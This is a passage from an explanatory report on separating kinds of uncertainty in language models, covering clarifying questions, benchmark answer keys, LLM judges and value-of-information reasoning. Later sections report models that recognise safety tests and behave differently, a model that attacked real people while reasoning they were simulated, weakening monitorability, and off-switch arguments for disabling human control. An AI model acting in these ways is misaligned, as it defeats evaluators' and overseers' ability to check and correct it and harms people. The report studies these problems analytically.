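The specification score was the best detector of incomplete inputs in every case, but on damaged passages it was only slightly better than the standard aleatoric score. A model that cannot find the answer in a passage tends to spread its guesses, which already raises its ordinary entropy. An ambiguous search question looks complete, so a model may confidently answer one reading of it. On these questions the standard scores were no better than chance, and only the specification score was useful. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) had already found this weakness in the probabilities that language models gave their answers, which helped to assess missing knowledge but could not detect uncertainty about what a question meant.

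Images gave a similar result. The researchers hid 10% or 30% of a picture behind gray masks and had an image generator fill the gaps in five ways. The specification score identified the more heavily masked picture with an AUROC of 0.66 on one dataset and 0.69 on the other, and no other score exceeded 0.58. As the masks grew, only the specification term's share of the total rose. In the standard split without clarifications, both terms grew and their shares stayed almost the same, so that split did not show that the extra uncertainty came from the hidden part of the picture.

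The extra term did not help predict wrong answers. The residual score was usually the best of the three new scores, but the standard aleatoric score beat it with every ensemble on both text datasets.

The residual score's success on AmbigQA also casts doubt on its name. A clear trivia question has one correct answer, so an ideal predictor would have almost no uncertainty left. But the ensembles answered only 23% to 36% of the clear questions correctly, so the residual score must have detected mostly the models' ignorance, which is what Hou and colleagues said the remainder measures. The recommended response to residual uncertainty is to abstain, but a web search would have answered many of these questions.

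A developer who only needs to know when to ask a clarifying question can use a single model instead of an ensemble. With single models, the specification score still reached 0.77 to 0.78 on CoQAR-U and 0.55 to 0.64 on AmbigQA.

These experiments did not involve asking users questions, so they test how well the score detects missing information, not how much a reply would help. The ensembles' accuracy gives some idea of that benefit, since they answered 87% to 92% of questions correctly with the full passage and 31% to 36% with the damaged one. Averaging over five invented completions raised accuracy only to 46% to 47%.

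On AmbigQA, clarifications improved accuracy on clear questions by 6 to 10 percentage points, nearly as much as on ambiguous ones. A clear question has no ambiguity to resolve, so the improvement probably came from facts that GPT-5.6 Luna added while rewriting it. Some of the measured variation between clarifications may also come from these added facts.

### Why questions and answers are not enough

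A railway company could record a million conversations that begin with "Will my train be on time?" and find that the right answer was "yes" in half of them. These records would fit a single train that is late half the time, in which case the residual term is one bit and the specification term is zero. They would also fit two trains, one always on time and one never, which reverses the two terms. They even fit the original example, where the residual term is 0.47 bits and the specification term is 0.53. More records of the same kind would only confirm the 50%, without showing which of these cases is the real one.

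Vashurin and colleagues prove that, in general, inputs and outcomes determine the Bayes risk but not how it divides into residual and specification uncertainty. Any estimate of the division therefore needs further information about the intents or an assumption about them. In their experiments, the estimate depends on which clarifications a generative model produces. The estimated specification term is zero if the clarifications omit the evening train, and too large if they include readings that no user would have in mind.

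They argue in their defense that every method of separating the two terms needs some model of the possible intents. They also found that the specification score was the best detector with each generator they tried, including an image generator that involved no language model. This is good evidence that the score ranks inputs sensibly, but weaker evidence that its values are accurate, which matters if a system is to ask a question whenever the expected gain exceeds some threshold. Hou's results suggest that detection depends heavily on the list of readings, since it improved so much when the annotators' readings replaced GPT-4's.

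*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) computes a similar split and cautions that the result measures how much responses vary under the chosen clarification procedure rather than true ambiguity. The result also depends on how similar two answers must be to count as the same. The paper measures similarity as e^(−γd²), where d is the distance between numerical representations of the answers and γ is a setting. If a model gives two answers equally often and d² is 0.5, the entropy is 0.72 bits when γ is 1 and 1 bit when γ is 100. The paper uses γ = 1 throughout, while *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* uses γ = 100 on one of its datasets.

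According to *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026), another source of error is that all these methods look for ambiguity in a model's answers, which also depend on what the model knows. A model that knows the end date of only one version of a television series may give that date for every version, so the ambiguity doesn't show up in the score. Two clarifications that mean the same thing can also lead the model to different answers because they are worded differently, and the score then indicates an ambiguity that doesn't exist.

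Their alternative uses a language model to write clarifications, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups, without generating any answers. If each reading has exactly one answer and no two readings share an answer, this entropy equals the mutual information that Hou and colleagues calculate, so generating answers adds computation but no information. On three benchmarks, covering search questions, questions about images and database queries, the average AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.61 for the best answer-based method. The gain is small, but the method generated 4 to 26 times less text.

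Leaving out the answers can also lead a system to ask unnecessary questions. In "What is the tallest building in the world?", height could be measured to the highest occupied floor or to the tip of the spire, and the same building may be tallest either way. If it is, and the two readings are equally likely, their entropy is one bit, but the specification uncertainty is zero because the user's reply would not change the answer. Nahum and colleagues respond that the distinction may matter later in the conversation. Until it does, asking about it would waste the user's time.

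### The case for a separate category

Researchers who disagree about the labels recommend the same action, which is the strongest evidence that this uncertainty deserves a name. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the calculation to an agent's next action instead of its answer. The agent proposes several interpretations of the user's goal and estimates what it would do under each. Three groups have now named and used the two resulting numbers as follows.

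| | Variation across readings | Uncertainty left once the reading is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Aleatoric: clarify the question | Epistemic: give the model more knowledge |
| Vashurin and colleagues | Specification: ask the user | Residual aleatoric: abstain |
| Li and colleagues | Aleatoric: ask the user | Epistemic: check with a tool |

Everyone in the middle column goes to the user. In the right-hand column, the same number leads to three different responses, probably because it mixes chance, ignorance and facts that the agent hasn't looked up yet.

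The information that removes this uncertainty also comes from the user rather than from more training. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* gave uncertainty about a question's meaning its own name, "denotational", and Kirchhof and colleagues describe uncertainty about the user's task as neither strictly aleatoric nor epistemic.

A category is more useful if it can be measured, and the evidence that this one can be is reasonable but uneven. The specification score detected ambiguous questions that the standard scores missed, but with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.67, a model relying on it would still make many wrong decisions about when to ask.

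### The case against

Specification uncertainty is part of the aleatoric term, as critics can point out, and a user's reply is one more input feature of the kind *JUCAL* describes. It is still useful to name this part separately. The standard aleatoric term for the train question is one bit whether the user can remove all of it, half of it or none, so a system that has only the total cannot determine how much the user can remove.

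A more serious objection is that the same reasoning would justify any number of categories. If reducibility depends on which sources are allowed, as Young argues, every new source, such as a search engine, a sensor or a second doctor, could have its own kind of reducible uncertainty.

*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) already divides a language model's uncertainty into three categories: input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and the randomness of sampling words. It proposes asking a clarifying question to address ambiguity, retrieving information or adding training data to fill knowledge gaps, and changing the sampling method to address randomness. The paper presents the division as a diagnostic tool whose parts need not add up to a total.

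Input ambiguity is a sensible category, but their measure of it can be misleading. They rewrite the prompt in five ways that preserve its meaning and check whether the answers differ. In one example, the question is which Andrew Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the United States on December 10, 1993. The question is clear, but the answers to the five versions differed enough to give an input-ambiguity score of 0.72. The suggested remedy is to ask the user for clarification, but here she would have nothing to add. The score did help predict errors on trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.76, but it measures the model's sensitivity to wording, which Nahum and colleagues warn against mistaking for ambiguity.

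The third objection is that the expected loss reduction from *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* already measures the uncertainty that a question can remove. If the policy is to ask which train the user means, she always answers correctly, and the chatbot knows how reliable each train is, the expected reduction is 0.53 bits, exactly the same as the specification term. The expected loss reduction can also account for a wrong reply or a chatbot that makes poor use of a right one, which the specification term leaves out.

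### A user who does not know

Suppose a colleague booked the ticket, and the user has no idea which train she is on. The specification uncertainty is still 0.53 bits, because learning which train it is would reduce the expected loss by that much, but asking her would not reduce it at all. If she vaguely remembers the train and is right 80% of the time, her reply would move the probability of "yes" to 0.74 or 0.26 and reduce the expected loss by only 0.17 bits.

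The category leads to the wrong advice here because it is defined by what fully revealing the missing information would achieve, regardless of who could reveal it. Vashurin and colleagues use "intent" for any fully specified version of the input, which includes facts as well as wishes. In CoQAR-U, the missing information was the passage's evidence for the answer. Someone asking about a passage would not normally know what a deleted sentence said, so much of the best evidence for specification uncertainty concerns gaps that a person with the original document could fill but the person asking could not.

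Expected loss reduction gets this case right if the system has some idea of what the user knows. Otherwise, the system would have to guess how reliable her reply will be, just as it has to guess the possible readings.

### A question about whose values count

When annotators hold firm but opposing preferences, specification uncertainty works well as a category for a system that serves one person at a time, because that person can say which answer she prefers.

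The formula for specification uncertainty works badly for a decision that applies to all the annotators. Suppose a developer must choose one answer for everyone and is torn between majority rule and a rule that maximizes average benefit, which select different answers. If she treats the correct rule as the unknown intent and gives each a probability of one half, the formula returns one bit of specification uncertainty, as if somebody could remove it by answering a question. But the annotators can only tell her what they prefer and how strongly. Someone with the authority to choose a rule could end the uncertainty, but that would be a decision, and the formula treats it as the discovery of an existing fact.

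Expected loss reduction doesn't help either, because it requires a loss function, and the dispute is over whose losses that function should include and how much weight each should get. This case therefore counts against extending the new category to value conflicts and against the claim that the decision-theoretic measure leaves nothing out.

### A fact that retrieval could supply

Suppose the person asking about the Harry Potter film has said she means Japan, and the chatbot is uncertain which of two dates is correct. The question is now fully specified and an ideal predictor would know the date, so the uncertainty is epistemic by Vashurin's definition, and the matching action is to improve the model. Looking up the date is quicker and leaves the model unchanged. The estimated scores could lead to a worse choice, because a single model's uncertainty about the date would appear in the residual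 term, for which the recommended action is to abstain.

The number of free seats on a flight is harder to classify. It cannot be determined from the conversation alone, so the uncertainty is aleatoric given the conversation. If a developer includes the seat count in the fully specified input, the uncertainty becomes specification uncertainty, even though the customer doesn't know the count either. Looking it up in the airline's database would remove the uncertainty.

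Li and colleagues classified 19,022 steps from simulated customer-service conversations by where the missing information was. In 89.1% of the steps it was in the outside world, such as in the company's records or rules, and in 10.9% it was with the user. If asking the user deserves its own category because it is a distinct action with a distinct source, checking a database deserves one even more.

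Their agent uses both terms to decide where to get information. It asks the user when different interpretations of her goal would lead to different actions. Otherwise, it consults the tools if it is still unsure what to do. The order matters because the agent may not know which facts to look up until it knows the goal. In one example, a customer wants to move to a "later" flight. An agent that only asks questions requests a ticket number it could have found itself, and an agent that only checks records books the wrong flight because it never finds out what the customer means by "later". The combined method completed 28.17% of tasks on average, about 4.6 percentage points more than the best earlier method, and took fewer steps. Li and colleagues say they use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" only as practical labels for the source of the missing information.

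For most missing facts, a system would do better with a list of available sources and the expected gain from each than with another general category. The user's wishes are a special case because no record has more authority on them than the user. A database can correct a customer who misremembers her ticket number, but not one who says which flight she would prefer. Her answer may still be unstable, like the ratings that some annotators changed when they saw the same reply again. But the system can ask her what she wants, and the standard scores can completely miss its uncertainty about that. This justifies a separate name for uncertainty about a person's wishes, with a narrower meaning than either "uncertainty that a question can remove" or the specification term as Vashurin and colleagues define it.

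## Tests whose answer key is itself uncertain

Researchers check whether a method measures the right kind of uncertainty by testing it against an answer key. Most tests of language models accept only one answer to each question. These tests can show that a method detects errors, but not that it separates ignorance from ambiguity, because the questions contain almost no ambiguity.

### Questions with one right answer

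*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) splits the expected log loss into the entropy of the true answers (aleatoric) and the prediction's divergence from their distribution (epistemic). Vashurin and colleagues use the same split before they add the user's intent. The question of where in England Judi Dench was born has one right answer, so the entropy is zero and the whole loss is epistemic. It equals −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer.

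When a question has one right answer, low confidence always indicates ignorance. If a model gives no answer more than 70%, the right answer can't have more than 70% either, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.51 bits. High confidence is a less reliable sign of knowledge because the model may be wrong, but a model with a low average loss can't be confidently wrong often. A wrong answer held with 99% confidence adds at least 6.6 bits to the loss on that question. If the average loss is 0.5 bits and the model is this confident on half the questions, at most 15% of its confident answers can be wrong. Similar reasoning applies to ensembles, since the mutual-information term can't exceed the total entropy.

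Tomov and colleagues use these bounds to explain why so many methods look good on standard tests. The bound for hesitant answers holds for every question, but the one for confident answers holds only on average, so it doesn't rule out a confident mistake on a particular question. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current methods measure how consistent a model's answers are, not whether they are correct, so they miss errors the model repeats every time.

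The bounds fail when a question has several right answers. One test question asks for an essential component of the fire triangle. Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct, and Tomov and colleagues estimate their true probabilities as 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The table applies their definition to two predictions, first for a question with one right answer, which the confident model gets right, and then for the fire triangle question, where the confident model favors oxygen.

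| Model's prediction | Entropy (bits) | Epistemic part, one right answer | Epistemic part, fire triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third for each of three answers | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.01 |
| 98% for one answer, 1% for each of the others | 0.16 | 0.03 | 3.15 |

The hesitant prediction is worse for the first question and better for the second. No formula that uses only the model's prediction can distinguish the two situations, because the prediction is the same in both.

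An ensemble can go wrong in the same way. If each of three models is certain of a different component of the fire triangle, the mutual information is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three models, yet their average is almost exactly right. Still, if the models were a faithful sample of what the truth might be, the mutual information would equal the epistemic part averaged over those possibilities, so it could be wrong about the fire triangle and right on average. Experiments would have to show whether real ensembles come close to this.

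### What happened on ambiguous questions

Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer probabilities for their experiment. They took two sets of questions, MAQA and AmbigQA, and counted how often each answer appeared in English Wikipedia together with the question's keywords. A language model checked that the passages stated the fact. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they counted 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so the answer key gives Elsa a probability of 67%. This produced 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

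They then tested six language models with between 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each score in the table is the probability that a method correctly ranks two questions by epistemic uncertainty, so guessing gives 0.5. TriviaQA is a standard set of questions that each have one right answer.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
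| Entropy of one model's answers, grouped by meaning | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the generated answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Linear probe of one model's internal state | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

Ensemble disagreement scored among the best methods on TriviaQA but no better than chance on MAQA. The linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was the weakest of the seven methods on TriviaQA for five of the six models. On MAQA it was the best or tied for best for all six. The researchers had trained it on examples whose epistemic uncertainty they knew, which helped it. Still, a developer who chose a method by its TriviaQA score would have rejected the one that did best on MAQA.

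On the most ambiguous questions, many methods did worse than chance. A model that gives a low-entropy answer to a question with many valid answers has probably left out most of them, so low entropy becomes a sign of error. Interpreting the entropy therefore requires already knowing how ambiguous the question is.

A model that always answers "oxygen" is correct every time, yet the key assigns it a large epistemic error because Wikipedia mentions heat and fuel about as often. It isn't obvious that a model should match these frequencies, and Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach them with unlimited data. Counts from two other text collections gave similar probabilities, which shows that the frequencies are stable but not that they are the right target. The near-chance scores may therefore reflect faults in the key as well as in the methods.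 The argument about the fire triangle doesn't depend on Wikipedia, since it works for any true distribution with several likely answers.

AmbigQA also shows how much the labels depend on the tester. Hou and Vashurin used its questions as examples of uncertainty that a clarification could remove. Tomov and colleagues use questions from the same source, but limit their study to ambiguity that no clarification can resolve. Asking for "one princess" leaves the user nothing to clarify, but the question's aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only because of that wording.

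### Whether a model can separate the knowable from the unknowable

An earlier experiment, *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024), used a larger model as the answer key to study predictions of the next word in ordinary text. The next word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" is nearly fixed, so a model that is uncertain about it lacks a fact. But many continuations of "Vänern is" are natural, so even a perfect model would be uncertain there.

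The researchers ran a small and a large model from the same family on text that neither had seen in training, such as newly created Wikipedia articles. When the small model was unsure, they labeled its uncertainty epistemic if the large model was confident and aleatoric if the large model was also unsure. They then trained probes to predict the label from the small model's activations alone.

The probes ranked an epistemic case above an aleatoric one more than 90% of the time in tests with LLaMA models of 7 and 65 billion parameters, among others. Probes trained on Wikipedia did so more than 80% of the time on other kinds of text, such as code. To rule out shortcuts, the researchers compared words about which the small model was roughly equally unsure, and balanced the words just before them.

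Another method needs no training. The small model generates a possible next word, is shown the sentence with that word filled in, and then predicts the next word of the original sentence again. If the model lacks the fact, it should tend to repeat the word it was shown, as if it were new information, whereas if several continuations are good, its prediction should stay spread across them. This method did better than chance at predicting whether the large model was confident.

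The results suggest that language models represent something about the source of their uncertainty, even though their output probabilities don't show it. But the score above 90% comes from the easiest version of the task, which left out words for which the large model made moderately uncertain predictions. The labels also depend on the large model, which has 65 billion parameters. If it can't predict a date, the date counts as unknowable, and a better model would change the label even with the same text and small model. The probes used by Tomov and colleagues had a harder task, ranking whole answers on a continuous scale, so their lower scores don't contradict the earlier result.

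Newer benchmarks are designed to include the answer key from the start. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) labels its questions by the source of the uncertainty, and *ProbabilityBench* (2026) uses problems whose true uncertainty is known exactly.

### Ratings with more than one defensible answer

For properties such as helpfulness or toxicity, the answer key usually comes from people. Developers increasingly use a language model, called a judge, to rate the outputs of other systems, and they check the judge against human ratings. Several people rate each item, and the developer reduces their ratings to one "gold" label and chooses the judge that agrees with the labels most often.

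*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this procedure can pick the wrong judge when an item has several defensible ratings. Usually a rater must choose one option, even if she finds more than one reasonable. The alternative is to let her select all the options she considers reasonable, which the paper calls a *response set*.

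Suppose raters must label each of 100 comments "toxic" or "not toxic". Forty are clearly toxic and 20 are clearly not. For the other 40, every rater finds either label defensible but picks "not toxic" when forced to choose. Judge A gets all the clear cases right and calls the borderline comments toxic. Judge B calls the borderline comments not toxic, as the raters do, but misses 15 of the clearly toxic ones.

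| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the forced label | 60% | 85% |
| Gives a label that raters find defensible | 100% | 85% |
| Removes comments that could reasonably be called toxic | 80 of 80 | 25 of 80 |

Judge B does much better than Judge A by the usual measure, although Judge A never gives an indefensible label. Judge B's advantage comes entirely from labeling borderline cases the way people do when their instructions hide that the cases are borderline. If the developer wants to remove every comment that someone could reasonably call toxic, Judge B misses more than two thirds of them.

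Guerdan and colleagues also found the effect with real systems. They used five commercial language models to judge toxicity on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments. The judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that accounts for response sets.

They describe the votes on an item as the result of three steps. Each rater has a stable response set, which she would endorse if she rated carefully. She may make an error in reporting it. Then, if the set contains more than one option, she has to pick. In symbols,

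**O = F E θ**

where θ gives the share of raters with each stable response set, the matrix E contains the probabilities of error, F contains the probabilities of picking each option from a set, and O is the resulting share of votes. Differences in θ between raters include the pluralism described earlier, and E covers the label noise. F adds a source of variation that belongs to neither, because it arises from the form of the question.

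The votes alone can't reveal θ. If 40% of votes are for "toxic", perhaps 40% of raters consider it the only defensible label and 60% reject it, or perhaps every rater finds both labels defensible and picks "toxic" 40% of the time. Guerdan and colleagues point out that adding a "maybe" option is enough to separate the two cases, provided the instructions tell raters to use it whenever they find both labels defensible.

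Correcting an existing dataset is harder because the developer has to know how often people who voted "toxic" would also have accepted "not toxic", and forced votes don't record this. The model also assumes that all raters have the same error rates. This is doubtful, since Ghafouri and colleagues found large differences in consistency between annotators, but the assumption matters less for choosing between judges than for estimating exact shares.

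### The error bar on a benchmark score

Even with a perfect answer key, a benchmark score is uncertain, and one can divide its uncertainty in the same way as the votes of annotators. A system answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ. These probabilities differ between questions because some questions are harder, and the result on a single question can change from one run to the next because language models choose their words partly at random. If the questions are an independent sample from a larger pool, the variance of the average score is

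**variance = (variance of pᵢ between questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / repeats) / number of questions**

Suppose both components are 0.10, which fits a system that scores about 72%. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

| Questions | Runs per question | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.020 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 100 | 50,000 | 0.014 |
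| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.006 |

Running each of the 500 questions ten times cuts the standard error from 0.020 to 0.015. More repeats cannot take it below 0.014, because the 500 questions may be harder or easier on average than the pool they came from. Using the same 5,000 runs to test 5,000 different questions once each cuts it to 0.006.

As with the noisy annotators, averaging over repeated runs removes the uncertainty one would call aleatoric, which here is the randomness between runs.

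The relevant error also depends on what the score is for. A developer who cares only about these 500 questions can ignore the variance between them, and ten repeats reduce the standard error from 0.014 to 0.0045. Someone comparing two systems on the same questions can often ignore much of that variance too, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. But the formula understates the error if the questions come in groups. With 100 passages and five equally difficult questions on each, the standard error is 0.035 after one run, and ten repeats only reduce it to 0.032.

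None of these figures accounts for mistakes in the key. If 10% of the questions have two defensible answers and the key accepts only one, a flawless system that picks either with equal probability will lose five percentage points on average. That is more than three times the standard error after ten repeats, and a larger test with the same kind of key would not remove this loss.

### Models that suspect a test

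The formula also assumes that the test questions come from the same pool as the situations the system will meet in use. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't test this assumption. It is especially doubtful in safety tests, because the system may recognize the test and behave differently.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI has called such awareness an important limitation of its testing because models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

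In a simplified example, a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, where an unsafe model behaves well whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves in 10% of other runs. Both kinds of model pass every test they suspect, so a thousand such passes leave the odds even. If the model suspects nothing in 40 of the runs and passes those too, the probability that it is unsafe falls to about 1.5%. A model that suspects a test in 96% of runs would suspect nothing in about 40 of a thousand, and those 40 would supply all the evidence about whether it is safe.

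This has the same structure as Young's hidden bit, where a million labels from one source give no information about the bit but a few from another are enough to identify it. Treating suspicion of a test as mechanism-reducible uncertainty, which only a different kind of evidence can remove, is this report's interpretation, not AISI's.

The example assumes that suspicion always makes a test result unreliable. But a model may suspect that it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would, so the 96% doesn't measure how often the results were misleading. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it, which would make even the 40 runs less informative.

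Anthropic's own investigation came closer to measuring an effect. Investigators with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts of automated safety audits. A judge model then found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema (2026) reports these figures in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the choices changed. Without knowing the direction and size of the change, nobody can correct the test results for it.

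Some test results are informative even when the model suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators advise counting bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation. A model that can wrongly persuade itself that real people are simulated could do the same in ordinary use. Good behavior in a suspected test is harder to interpret, because a safe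 model and a merely cautious one would both behave well.

Evaluators can look for a different kind of evidence by making tests more like real use. AISI built software, based on the testing framework Petri, that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered that they might be in a test much less often in these simulations than in the standard version of Petri. AISI also investigated whether models could tell the simulations from records of real coding work by its own staff. If a model could not tell them apart, that would be better evidence that the test resembles deployment than any number of repeated runs, but only for that kind of work.

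The most direct evidence comes from monitoring an AI system in actual use, typically with a second AI that reads its actions and reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

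## When an AI system should ask a human

Asking a human beforehand might prevent a mistake that monitoring could only reveal afterward. Whether an agent should ask depends on how much a mistake would matter as well as how uncertain the agent is. A shopping agent may be very uncertain whether its user prefers navy or black socks, and almost certain that she still lives at her old address. Asking about the address is probably still more useful to her, because sending the socks to the wrong place would be worse than choosing the wrong color.

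### What a question is worth

Decision theorists worked out how to value information in the 1960s. They take the loss expected from acting now and subtract both the loss expected after the answer and the cost of asking:

**value of asking = expected loss now − expected loss after the answer − cost of asking**

This is the expected reduction in loss from *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, minus the cost of the question.

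Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80% chance that its user wants report A and a 20% chance that she wants report B. Producing the wrong one means a loss of 10, and asking her means a loss of 1 in time and attention. If the agent acts now, it produces A and expects to lose 2. If she always answers correctly, the expected loss after her answer is 0, so asking is worth 2 − 0 − 1 = 1.

Now suppose she is right only 80% of the time, perhaps because she has half forgotten what her boss wanted. If she answers "A", the agent produces A, as it would have anyway. If she answers "B", her answer exactly offsets the agent's earlier belief and leaves the odds even, so the agent still can't do better than A. The expected loss from the agent's choice stays at 2, and asking her adds 1.

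| How often the answer is right | Expected loss after the answer | Entropy removed (bits) | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 80% | 2 | 0.18 | −1 |

An agent that chooses questions by how much they reduce its uncertainty might ask one even if the answer would be unreliable, since even the least reliable answer removes some entropy. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) object to this rule in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* because it ignores whether the answer improves what the agent does next.

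Whether to ask also depends on the stakes. At the same 80% confidence, a reliable answer is worth 19 if the loss from the wrong report is 100, and −0.2 if the loss is 4. Under a rule such as "ask whenever confidence is below 90%", the system would ask in both cases. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares such thresholds with the full calculation. In its method, a language model assigns probabilities to what the user might want, simulates the user's possible answers to each candidate question, and revises the probabilities for each answer. It asks the best question only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking. The tasks included guessing an animal, worth 1 point, and diagnosing a disease, worth 10. Without tuning, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. On the combined guessing and diagnosis task, with a penalty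 of 0.01 per question, it scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold.

Sometimes it is better to act and let the user object. If she can correct a wrong report with a loss of 3, acting now has an expected loss of only 0.6, which is less than the loss from asking a question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this option into their agent, which then often judged that asking had no advantage over acting and accepting a correction. On household tasks where the setup did not include corrections, the agent satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask for clarification, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Language models played the users in these tests, and real people may not notice an error in time to correct it. General-purpose reasoning agents adapted poorly and asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort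 increased.

The calculation requires a list of possible answers, an estimate of how reliable they are, and the losses. It doesn't require classifying the uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic. Specification uncertainty is the special case in which the answer is perfectly reliable and asking for it adds no loss. In the example, such an answer would be worth 2.

### The off-switch game

The same reasoning can give a system an incentive to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human, but which is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once and bypass her control, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, she can let it proceed or switch it off.

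Suppose the robot thinks its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 5 to her and a 20% chance of being worth −10. Switching off is worth 0.

| Robot's choice | If the plan is good (80%) | If the plan is bad (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 5 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who judges correctly | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Wait for a human who decides by coin toss | 2.5 | −5 | 1 |

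Waiting for a human who judges correctly is worth 2 more than acting, because she prevents a loss of 10 in one case out of five. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad. The human's decision about whether to switch the robot off gives it information about the plan, and they point out that their result is the standard theorem that free information can't hurt a rational decision-maker.

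The last row shows what happens if the robot treats her decision as random. It is as uncertain about its plan as before, but it no longer believes that her choice depends on whether the plan is good. The robot then does better by acting at once, and if it can disable the switch, it has a reason to do so.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about the plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

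**incentive to wait = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability that she overrides the robot**

The human's responsiveness is the average rate at which her probability of letting the robot's plan proceed rises with the plan's value to her. She overrides the robot when she chooses differently from its best guess. The robot's incentive to wait for her decision depends on its uncertainty multiplied by her responsiveness, so even a very uncertain robot has no incentive to wait if it thinks her responsiveness is zero.

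Calling uncertainty about the goal irreducible has the same effect if the system takes the label literally. If no answer could change its beliefs, the system can replace the two possible values, 5 and −10, with their probability-weighted average, 2, and act as though it were certain. The Arbital article *Problem of fully updated deference* likewise concludes that an AI has no incentive to defer to anyone if no observation could resolve its moral uncertainty.

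A milder version of this problem occurs in reward modeling. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses an ensemble of reward models to decide which comparisons deserve an expensive label from a trusted source. Before requesting any labels, it discards pairs of responses with an average entropy above about 0.87 bits, calling them "intrinsically ambiguous". The 70/30 split in the divided group of annotators has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so if the ensemble had learned that split perfectly, the method would discard the pair. This saves money if a label can only add one more vote, but nobody then asks the annotators why they disagree or how much the choice matters to them. Ignorance also raises the average entropy, so the filter may discard unfamiliar responses too, for which more labels would help.

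A robot has less reason to wait for a human who makes mistakes, and the more confident it is, the fewer mistakes it can tolerate. In the example, waiting is better than acting if the human is right at least two thirds of the time. If the robot is 95% sure that its plan is good, she has to be right about 90% of the time, and if it is 99% sure, 98%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring is sometimes wrong. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a later result by Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell that an agent can serve an imperfectly rational person better by acting on her inferred preferences than by following her literal instructions. A system that overestimates its knowledge could use the same reasoning to ignore an adult who is right.

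Designers can't fix this by making the system as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is too uncertain waits when it should act and becomes less useful. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot's usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

### When nothing is left to learn

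The best-known objection to this approach comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls it the problem of fully updated deference. If an AI defers because humans know something about its goal that it doesn't, it can learn what they know and then have no further reason to defer.

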